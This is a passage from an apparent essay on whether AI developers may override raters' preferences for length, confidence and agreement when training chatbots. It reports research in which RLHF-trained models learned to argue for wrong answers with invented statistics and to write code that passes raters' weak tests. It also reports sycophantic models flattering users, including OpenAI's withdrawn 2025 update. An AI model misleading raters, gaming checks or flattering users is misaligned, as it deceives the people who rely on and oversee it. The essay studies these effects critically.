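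Voters on Chatbot Arena do notice bad errors. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo label 29 properties of the answers in about 5,200 pairs, and estimated how much each property affected the vote when the others were equal. An answer with fewer severe errors won 63% of the time. An answer with fewer moderate errors won only 52% of the time, and having fewer minor errors made no difference (49%). Voters also disliked answers that admitted their limits.

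Surge AI, a company that sells human data to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of those, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Surge AI thinks the answer won because it looked more confident.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in the idea that free votes are worthless, and disagreeing with a vote doesn't prove it wrong, since many Arena questions have no single correct answer. If reviewers and voters each had to pick one of two answers, random voting would make them disagree about half the time. A disagreement rate of 52% would then mean that the votes carried no information about quality as Surge AI judges it, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that voters penalize severe errors.

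### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

The most direct evidence about length comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

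For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones. A third version had only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and no explanation.

Participants trusted answers with long explanations most, answers with short ones less, and answers with no explanation least. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to count as real. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never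 saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

Ratings normally mix belief with liking, but this experiment measured belief separately. It shows that people take length as a sign of correctness even when it isn't one. But participants never chose between a long and a short explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of raters' taste for length comes from that mistake and how much from enjoying the detail.

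### How far a confident tone can be trusted

Relying on a model's confidence is a mistake only if confidence is a poor sign that an answer is correct. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested how good a sign it is in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They gave three models about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages and prompted them to say how sure they were. On average, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, with rates ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For two versions of Llama 3.1, the averages were 39% and 49%.

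The researchers then recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of a model's reply ("I think it's..."). They chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the reply 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

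Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger by multiplying the two rates. For GPT-4o in English, this gives 0.66 × 0.11, or a 7.5% chance that a person relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. In Japanese the chance is 11.7%. These estimates are rough because they combine error rates on exam questions with people's behaviour on geography questions. It is also debatable whether people rely on the answers too much, since trusting a source two-thirds of the time when it is right 85% of the time seems reasonable if little is at stake.

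A more serious problem is that strong wording was a poor sign of accuracy. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure than when it didn't, and the Llama models were no more accurate when they sounded sure.

Tone is still a weak sign of correctness in newer work. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, but so were 40% of the unhedged ones.

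Those figures partly support raters who dislike hedging. Someone who knew nothing else about an answer would be right to trust it more if it had no hedge. This preference may help less when raters compare two answers to the same question, because models may hedge mainly on hard questions.

However, training a model on the rule can make the rule unreliable. A model that drops its hedges may win more votes without getting any more answers right. If the models in *Wrong with Confidence* dropped every hedge, about 44% of their unhedged answers would be wrong instead of 40%, and readers would have no warning on any of them. A developer can therefore defend a correction for confidence without accusing raters of bad judgment, because each rater's choice may be sensible even if training on thousands of such choices removes the signal they relied on.

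### What training does with mistaken approval

Wen and colleagues tried to measure this process from beginning to end. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers recruited 35 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. Participants had up to three minutes for each judgment in the reading task and up to ten in the programming task.

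These raters were trying to find the truth. In the reading task, they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. When they approved a wrong answer, they failed at their own aim.

The raters judged answers to 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

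| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

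Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. After training, the reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests.

The researchers also trained models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters were fooled far less often than after ordinary training. In the reading task, many marked themselves as unsure, because the model had learned to pick the right answer without learning to explain it well. A developer who looked only at approval would have had little reason to prefer these more accurate models.

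Later work has cast doubt on the main result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training setup had cut the reading passages to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information is part of a realistic setup, since people in a hurry can't check everything either.

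Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on general preferences with a newer model, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern seems fragile. They did not rerun the human study or the other two versions, though they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. They still consider the underlying risk plausible.

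The human results are still evidence that people approve wrong answers when the argument is persuasive, but it is now uncertain how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to exploit this. The repeat experiment also gives critics of corrections some support, because its reward model, trained on general human preferences, steered the language model towards correct answers once it had the passage to compare them with.

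By contrast, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common. On political questions, for example, the use of weasel words rose by about 10%.

### Would the preference survive the facts?

Defenders of corrections need a way to tell mistaken ratings from those that express a genuine taste. One test is whether the rater would keep her preference after learning which answer was right.

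If the voter who chose the confident answer about cake pans wanted to bake a cake, he would presumably abandon that answer once he learned that the round pan has little more than half the area of the other. His preference depended on a false belief, so a correction that stops the model from learning that preference gives him what he wanted.

Suppose two answers are both correct, one in 100 words and the other in 400, and the rater chooses the longer one. She may still prefer it after learning that both are correct, because she enjoys the background, and then the reply offers no grounds for correcting her. Or she may lose interest in it, because she chose it only for looking better researched. The test can therefore support correcting one rater but not another who made the same choice.

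In principle, developers could measure the difference with the length term from the Bradley-Terry formula. One group of raters would choose between pairs of correct answers without knowing that both were correct, and another group would choose between the same pairs after being told. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the length weight w is 0.8 for the uninformed group and 0.5 for the informed one. Then 0.3 of the weight came from treating length as a sign of correctness, and the other 0.5 reflects a taste that raters still had when they knew both answers were correct. A correction based on this reply would remove only the 0.3. Dropping the length term altogether, as style control does, would remove the 0.5 as well.

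The studies by Hosking, Wen, Steyvers and Rathi never asked people to choose again after learning the facts. *RLHS* (2025) describes a training method that comes closer, in which evaluators rate a chatbot's advice only after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether a product they bought on its recommendation had the features they needed. Someone who rates the advice immediately has to predict how things will turn out, and a chatbot can earn a better rating by making that prediction more optimistic.

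Checking whether one answer was right is not enough to judge a rater's taste for confidence, because a confident guess can be lucky. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is only 60% sure that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712 but states it without qualification. The date is right, so a rater who learned the facts would have no reason to give up her preference for the unqualified answer. But a model that answers this way whenever it is 60% sure will be wrong four times in ten.

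A rater judging an answer's confidence needs to know how often answers in that tone are right, which is a matter of calibration. DeVilling points out that good internal probabilities are not enough. A model may be right on 70% of the questions where its internal confidence is 70%, but if it answers them all with "The answer is X", its readers can't tell that they should be careful.

### What critics can say in return

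A critic can accept all this evidence and still say that ignorance is a reason to inform people before overriding them. Mill's traveller should be free to cross the damaged bridge once he knows about the damage. Developers can often inform raters more easily than anyone could warn the traveller.

People use good information when they get it. Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence and found that participants judged those answers more accurately. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers put hedges only on statements they knew to be wrong. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements hardly changed.

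But those hedges worked so well because the researchers knew the right answers. When the AI system hedged according to its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct statements. People rated correct statements at 59 on a 100-point scale of correctness when they were hedged, compared with 82 when they weren't. Instructions alone may not do much either, since Hosking's crowdworkers missed most errors even though they had been told to look things up. The critic's point is still a good reason to try informing raters first, and to use corrections only when developers can't give raters the information they need.

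Critics can also question whether developers would judge any better. Participants in Steyvers's experiments who claimed more knowledge of a subject were no better at spotting wrong answers, though few of them were real specialists. Wen and colleagues screened their raters for skill, and they warn that developers who spot-check answers can be misled by the same errors. The experts in MultiPref also preferred wordier answers, though less strongly than non-experts. If everyone makes the same mistakes, replacing a rater's opinion with a developer's gains little.

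A developer can, however, base a length correction on a measurement of how much length misleads people on questions with known answers, rather than on an opinion of any answer. Raters could check this reason for the correction and might well accept it. But the measurement comes from exam questions and trivia, and developers may then apply it to requests for advice or essays, where length may be more useful.

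The hardest rejoinder to dismiss is that a user may want a firm answer and accept the risk that it is wrong. Someone choosing between two films for the evening gains little from a paragraph of caveats. If he knows that about one in seven of a model's firm answers is wrong and still prefers them, his preference is informed, and overriding it for his own good would be strong paternalism.

Developers can satisfy much of this taste without making the model sound surer than it should. A model can recommend one film and add that it is only fairly confident. In Caoui's estimates, voters disliked a tentative tone but didn't prefer an assertive tone to a neutral one, so such an answer may not lose votes. A user can accept a risk only if he has some idea of its size. If a model sounds equally sure of everything, he can't tell how large the risk is, so his choice of the firm answer is poor evidence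 that he has accepted it.

### When answers become harder or easier to check

As models improve, some of their mistakes become harder to find. Once a model outperforms the specialists in a field, a company can no longer hire raters who reliably catch its errors, and ratings are likely to depend more on how an answer looks. This strengthens the claim that raters cannot check the answers they judge. It also makes a correction harder to justify, because developers need known answers to measure how far length or confidence misleads people. Without known answers, developers have to assume that what they learned from easier questions still holds.

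In other fields, a computer can do the checking. This helps only if the check is thorough, as Wen's programming task shows. Each problem had 34 tests on average, but ordinary training rewarded models for passing just two simple ones. One resulting program passed all four tests a rater wrote and convinced the rater that it was correct, although it passed only 27% of the full set. When the researchers rewarded models for passing every test, correctness improved.

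Where a thorough automatic check for correctness exists, developers can use it to discard the wrong answers, then ask raters which of the remaining ones they would rather read. Raters' inability to check answers is then no longer a reason to overrule their choices.

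## The reply that people other than the user bear the costs

A user who knows what he likes and can check an answer can still leave someone else worse off by getting what he wants. For example, a manager who enjoys long memos might have a model write one and send it to thirty colleagues. A developer who shortens the model's memos for the colleagues' sake isn't acting for the manager's good, so the correction isn't paternalistic.

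This reply relies on the harm principle from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that power may be used over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. He applied the principle to the law and to the pressure of public opinion, and a correction to a chatbot is milder than most of what he had in mind. But he didn't think every harm to others justifies interference. For example, he thought society shouldn't stop someone from succeeding in a crowded profession, even though that disappoints their rivals.

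It also matters whether the people harmed have consented to the harm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin explains that a ban on making cigarettes is paternalistic because informed smokers consent to the harm. A factory's neighbours don't consent to its smoke, so limiting pollution isn't paternalistic. A colleague who has to read his manager's memos is in the neighbours' position. Someone who subscribes to a newsletter knowing that a model writes it is more like the smoker.

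### When a developer has both motives

Developers who shorten answers may want to help both users and their colleagues. Because Dworkin's definition includes the word "only", any sincere concern for the colleagues would clear the developers of paternalism. That standard seems too easy to meet, since almost any answer could affect somebody else. A stricter test is whether concern for other people would have been enough reason by itself to shorten the answers.

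This test also applies to the size of a correction. Suppose, for illustration, that raters' choices give length a weight of 0.8, and that sparing recipients would justify lowering it to 0.6. If a developer lowers it to zero, sparing recipients justifies only a quarter of the correction. The rest is paternalism unless the developer has another defence, such as evidence that raters mistook length for accuracy.

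### People who receive what a model wrote

The best-known evidence about recipients comes from a survey of 1,150 American desk workers, which the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab ran in August and September 2025. It asked about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 40% had received some in the past month and reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each instance. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month.

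These figures are the workers' own estimates. Recipients also had to judge for themselves whether a colleague had used AI and whether the work was poor. BetterUp has an interest in the result, since its *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* presents the findings next to an advertisement for the company's platform.

The two-hour figure also overstates the time AI added. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* gives a slightly lower average of 1 hour and 51 minutes, only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had done the work without AI, so recipients would apparently have spent most of that time anyway. *Workslop*, a research paper based on 962 American desk workers, puts the total at about 3.4 hours a month for each recipient. If the same proportion of that time was extra, AI added about 37 minutes a month.

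Evidence from 2026 is broader but not much stronger. By March, BetterUp and the Stanford lab had surveyed nearly 2,300 workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, but the results are still self-reports. Among Canadian desk workers, 44% said they had received workslop in the past month. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 about what they expect of one another when they share work done with AI. They connect workslop to an older problem, that workplace software can benefit one person by shifting work to someone who gets nothing from it. But they studied expectations and didn't measure how long anyone's work took.

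None of these surveys compared long texts with short ones, so they can't show how much time a length correction would save. Length is clearly part of the complaint. The journalist Katie Jacobs describes workslop as often too long, hard to read or missing important context, and health care workers in the 2025 survey complained of long AI-generated reports in which patients diagnosed themselves from fitness-tracker data. But BetterUp's examples of workslop also include summaries that are too short. A model that wrote less would make those summaries worse and wouldn't supply missing context.

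Text from a model is sometimes shorter than what a person would have written. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 496 human-written articles while keeping the information the same. They then estimated reading times with a second model trained on recordings of people's eye movements. The rewrites tended to be shorter, but the predicted reading time fell only slightly because the words were longer and rarer, and each took more time to read. Nobody read the articles for the study, but it suggests that cutting a text's length by a third may save its readers much less than a third of their time.

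### People affected by what a user does with an answer

An answer can also affect people who never see it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may then decide not to apologise. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them too much, in this kind of case.

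The researchers first tested how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In one example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from a real wish to understand the relationship.

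Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effect of such answers. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dilemma from the forum, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people chatted with a model for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.

People who got the flattering replies felt more strongly that they were in the right. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined dilemmas and 10% in the live chats. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a flattering reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. If raters have the same taste, training on their choices will favour answers that more often leave other people without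 an apology.

The live chats were the most realistic of the experiments and showed the smallest effect. Their results are also the hardest to interpret as harm, because the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, and sometimes the other person may have been the one who should have apologised. The main results measure what people said they would do, not what they did. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise, not only from flattery making them less willing.

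In July 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, printed a response to it, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepts that training on users' preferences predictably produces flattery, but questions the study's comparison with people. Meng points out that people also flatter one another, so strangers' comments online may be a poor guide to how people behave in ordinary life (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warns that a less flattering model may seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

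In their response, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human standard fits, because people use the same model as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They defend comparing models with outsiders who have no stake in the conflict, since users often regard AI as a neutral source. They leave open whether a user's friends would flatter more or less than strangers do. This dispute is mainly about how unusual the models' flattery is compared with people's. It matters less for the harm principle, because a person who never gets an apology is no better off if a friend's flattery would also have kept the user from apologizing.

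### Does the result carry over to length and confidence?

Cheng and colleagues studied agreement, which concerns the content of an answer. Anyone using their result to defend correcting for length or confidence would have to show that longer or more confident answers change what users do and that other people are worse off as a result, not just that users like such answers.

One of the study's results counts against simply extending its findings from content to style. In the first experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and this made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Those depended on whether the reply took their side. But warmth isn't the same as confidence, and the researchers didn't vary how confident the reply sounded or separately vary its length.

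There are better reasons to expect confident wording to have an effect. Rathi and colleagues found that people often rely on firmly worded answers, even when they are wrong. If a parent asks how much medicine to give a child and the model states the wrong dose without hedging, the child could be harmed. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people also trusted long explanations more than they should have, so length could do harm in the same way. And in the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. A firm, detailed answer may well seem more objective, although they didn't test that.

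Each step is plausible, but these experiments don't show the whole sequence, in which a confident tone leads to a wrong decision that harms someone else. Confidence can also help third parties. If the model is right about the dose, a child is better off when the parent trusts it than when the parent hesitates over a heavily hedged answer. Concern for the child therefore supports matching the model's tone to how often it is right, rather than making it always sound less sure.

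### Harms and nuisances

Mill's principle allows interference only to prevent harm to others, and many of the effects reported in the workslop survey are milder than harm. Of the people who received workslop, 54% said they were annoyed, 38% confused and 22% offended. Mill thought society could bear inconvenience when a person's conduct breaks no duty to the public and hurts no identifiable individual. An unnecessarily long email inconveniences identifiable people, but most of them would hesitate to say it harmed them.

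Small burdens can add up, however. At 250 words a minute, an extra 500 words in the manager's memo takes each colleague two minutes to read, or an hour for all thirty of them. A model that tends to write long text could add the same two minutes for millions of people. Similarly, the exhaust from one car hurts hardly anyone, but governments regulate exhaust because there are so many cars. This is probably the best argument for treating long text as a harm, but it depends on the extra words being useless to most readers, which the surveys didn't measure.

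Some recipients lose more than a few minutes. MacLellan (2025), in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, 'workslop' is a giant time suck*, quotes a project manager who received poor AI-generated work from her supervisor. She felt unable to ask for a better version, so she did the work herself and fell behind on her other projects. She had not agreed to this and could not easily refuse. But the problem was poor work from someone with power over her, and a shorter document might have been just as poor.

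Overconfident text can do more serious damage than text that is too long. A recipient can skim a long text, but she may have no way to notice that a text sounds surer than it should. If a colleague forwards her a model's firm but mistaken summary of a contract, she may rely on it and sign the contract. Harm of that kind clearly falls under Mill's principle, though there is less evidence about how often it happens than about wasted time.

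Costs with no identifiable victim are at the other extreme. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* that people who get used to instant, compliant answers may carry the habit into how they treat one another. This could matter a great deal if true, but so far it is mostly a hypothesis. A developer who relied on it could justify almost any correction, since nearly every feature of a chatbot might affect how its users treat other people.

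### Which answers a correction may change

Even where the harm to others is real, it supports correcting only the answers that cause it. A person who asks a model about the Thirty Years' War and enjoys a long reply takes up nobody else's time. If she rates the reply, her rating may affect the answers other users get through training, but that is separate from the effects of the reply itself.

Developers can make this distinction in training by dropping the length term when the prompt asks for an email to a team and keeping it when the prompt asks for an explanation. The case for doing so is strong, because a rater who compares two drafts of an email usually isn't the person who will receive it. The ratings could therefore record senders' preferences perfectly without containing any information about what recipients want.

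Sorting prompts in this way would produce errors, because people copy explanations into reports, and a request for "a summary" may be for the user or for a client. The right line also depends on who would be harmed. A padded text wastes other people's time only if they read it. Bad advice can harm other people if the user acts on it, as with the friend who is owed an apology, even though only the user reads that answer.

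A user may also ask outright for a long memo. Changing the default length of memos interferes only slightly with users, who can undo it with a few words. Refusing the request would interfere much more, and saving a colleague two minutes is a weak reason to refuse.

The scope of a correction is also evidence of the developer's motive. If a developer shortens every answer by the same amount, including answers that only the user will read, concern for other readers can't explain the whole correction.

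### Whether senders are responsible instead

Critics can accept that long or overconfident text harms people and still deny that developers should do anything about it. They can argue that the manager chose to send the memo when he could have edited it or asked for a shorter one, and that his colleagues can complain to him.

Many people who work with AI seem to agree. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how programmers discuss the burden of AI-generated code, records the principle that whoever submits code is fully responsible for it, whether or not AI wrote it. Choudhuri and colleagues asked workers at Microsoft how much they wanted qualities such as ownership of results in an AI tool, and in 59% of their explanations, the workers said that accountability had to stay with people. These views rule out blaming the tool, but they don't settle how to divide responsibility between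 the sender and the company that trained the model.

In *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) blame employers. In their survey, 53% of workers admitted sending colleagues at least some AI-generated work that was unhelpful or of low quality, though Axios reported a figure of only 18% among those who use AI at work. Respondents mostly explained this by saying they were stretched too thin, and 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. Workers who felt competent and in control when using AI were half as likely to produce workslop, and trust within a team was associated with 61% less of it. If these associations reflect causes, employers could do a lot to reduce workslop without any change to the models. BetterUp sells help with doing this, so it has a reason to favour that conclusion.

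Senders are responsible for what they send, but developers can be responsible too. Drivers are responsible for how they drive, but governments also set emissions standards for carmakers, partly because a driver has little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust that other people will breathe. Similarly, a sender has little reason to edit when skipping it saves him time and only his colleagues have to read the result. People affected by a model's output have no say in the ratings unless they happen to be raters. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct flattery, because users prefer it and companies benefit when users return. They suggest that regulators could require audits of models before release.

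What a developer should leave to senders depends on what senders can see. Anyone can see that a memo is four pages long and ask the model for one page, so it is reasonable to hold the sender mainly responsible for its length. But he often can't tell that a confident sentence is a guess, for the same reasons that raters can't. The developer can measure how often the model's confident statements are wrong, and a sender who gets no warning can't warn his readers.

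## The reply that what people choose can differ from what serves them

A user can understand an answer, harm nobody by reading it, and still wish afterwards that he had got a different one. If people often choose answers they later regret, a chatbot trained on their choices may do little to improve their lives or further their purposes. Defenders of corrections can therefore argue that giving people what they pick does not always respect what they want.

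A developer who makes this argument comes closer to admitting paternalism than one who appeals to unchecked answers or harm to other people. She is acting against a person's choice for that person's own good, rather than fixing a factual mistake or protecting a bystander, and her defence is that the person would agree with her after thinking it over.

### A user with two selves

The most precise version of this argument comes from research on social media. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) asked why so many people regret the time they spend on platforms that work hard to please them. To set aside the common explanation that platforms put profit first, they imagined a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. They showed that such a platform can still make users worse off, because it infers what they want from what they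 do.

Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before she notices. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will take it away, even while she reaches for more. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. A host who only watches how much people eat can't tell the two cases apart.

In the formal model, the user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and she goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she moves straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place. Four quantities describe the situation:

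- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. At first the reflective self is interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her after subtracting what she gives up. Then she has had enough, but the impulsive self may keep going for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those items bring her nothing and cost her W each. Adding the phases together gives

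utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Engagement here is the number of items the user consumes, though the word can also cover return visits, thumbs-up clicks and other measures of use or approval. The platform observes her engagement but never her utility. If she expects her utility to be negative, she stays away, and her engagement and utility are both zero.

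Suppose W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.5, and the platform changes its content in a way that raises only p.

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items she consumes | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

When p rises from 0 to 0.75, her visits become two and a half times as long and she loses three quarters of the benefit. A platform that takes long visits as a sign of happy users would count the change as a success. If p kept rising, engagement would peak at the point where she gets no benefit from the visit, and any further increase would make her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies. They connect this pattern with people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts.

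Their main theorem also covers content that differs in other ways. If the content that maximises engagement is not the best for the user, it must be more moreish than the best content, or hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per item, or both. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

That second possibility fits detailed answers better than the potato chip example does, and it doesn't require an impulsive self. Suppose each paragraph of an explanation is an item, with p still at 0 and W at 1. If a concise explanation has v = 3 and q = 0.5, the reader stays for 2 paragraphs and gets a utility of 4. If a padded one has v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, she stays for 5 paragraphs and gets 2.5. She is sensible to keep reading in both cases, because every paragraph is worth more to her than stopping. But if she is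 offered only the padded version, she ends up worse off than she would have been with the concise one.

Engagement can still be useful despite the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A long answer may hold people's attention because it is good.

### Which self to believe

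Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could say the user has two inconsistent sets of preferences. They choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as her actual ones, and the impulsive self as an obstacle to satisfying them. They appeal to the common experience of choosing something in the moment that one doesn't really want, as the guest does when she eats from the bowl while hoping the host will move it. In their model, only the reflective self looks ahead. She weighs the whole visit, including what the impulsive self will do, while the impulsive self reacts to one item at a time.

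A critic would point out that the formula for utility gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. In the example, raising p to 0.75 adds three items, each of which lowers the user's utility by 1. If her enjoyment of them counted and came to more than 1 per item, the same change would have made her better off. The fall from 4 to 1 therefore depends partly on a decision about whose enjoyment matters, which no data on her behaviour could settle. Critics of preference purification similarly doubt whether the calmer judgment is the true one. The reflective self can also be too strict, as when someone feels guilty about an evening that did him good.

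Defenders can reduce the difficulty by relying on what users say. If the guest asks the host to move the bowl, she has consented and he isn't being paternalistic. If she tells him the next morning that she wishes he had moved it, he has weaker grounds for moving it next time than if she had asked, but the judgment is still hers. A soft paternalist might also allow him to move it if she was eating so mindlessly that she hardly chose to. If users have neither asked for shorter answers nor regretted the long ones, a developer who shortens answers for the users' own good is relying only on her own view of how people should read.

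### The update that users liked in tests

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that had done well with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had updated GPT-4o, then the default model, by combining several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

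OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few people's impressions against the good results and released the update.

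The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The blogger Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit user who reported that it had called his plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and encouraged him to put $30,000 into it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

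Clicks were probably only one cause of the flattery. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and how it weights them affects the result. It considers clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. The company believes its changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the flattery worse in some cases.

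A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, gave a less forgiving account. It reported that a test version called HH won because users came back more often, and that managers released it even though the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave favourable user data more weight than testers' misgivings.

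If users did come back more often, the case doesn't fit the two-selves model very well. In that model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so frequent returns ought to be a good sign. But the model also assumes that people can accurately judge what a visit is worth to them, and flattery interferes with that judgment. Someone who leaves a conversation convinced that his business plan is brilliant has a good reason to return, even if he was never impulsive. His problem is closer to that of a rater who can't check an answer.

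The episode is good evidence that approval in a test can be a poor guide to how people will judge a chatbot once they know it better, but weaker evidence that the people who approved were worse off. The people who clicked thumbs-up may not have been the ones who later complained, and OpenAI did not report whether anyone in the test group changed their mind.

The New York Times also found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. The cases don't show how often such harm occurs, but they suggest that a conversation can go very badly even when the person keeps choosing to continue it.

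### The model that users wanted back

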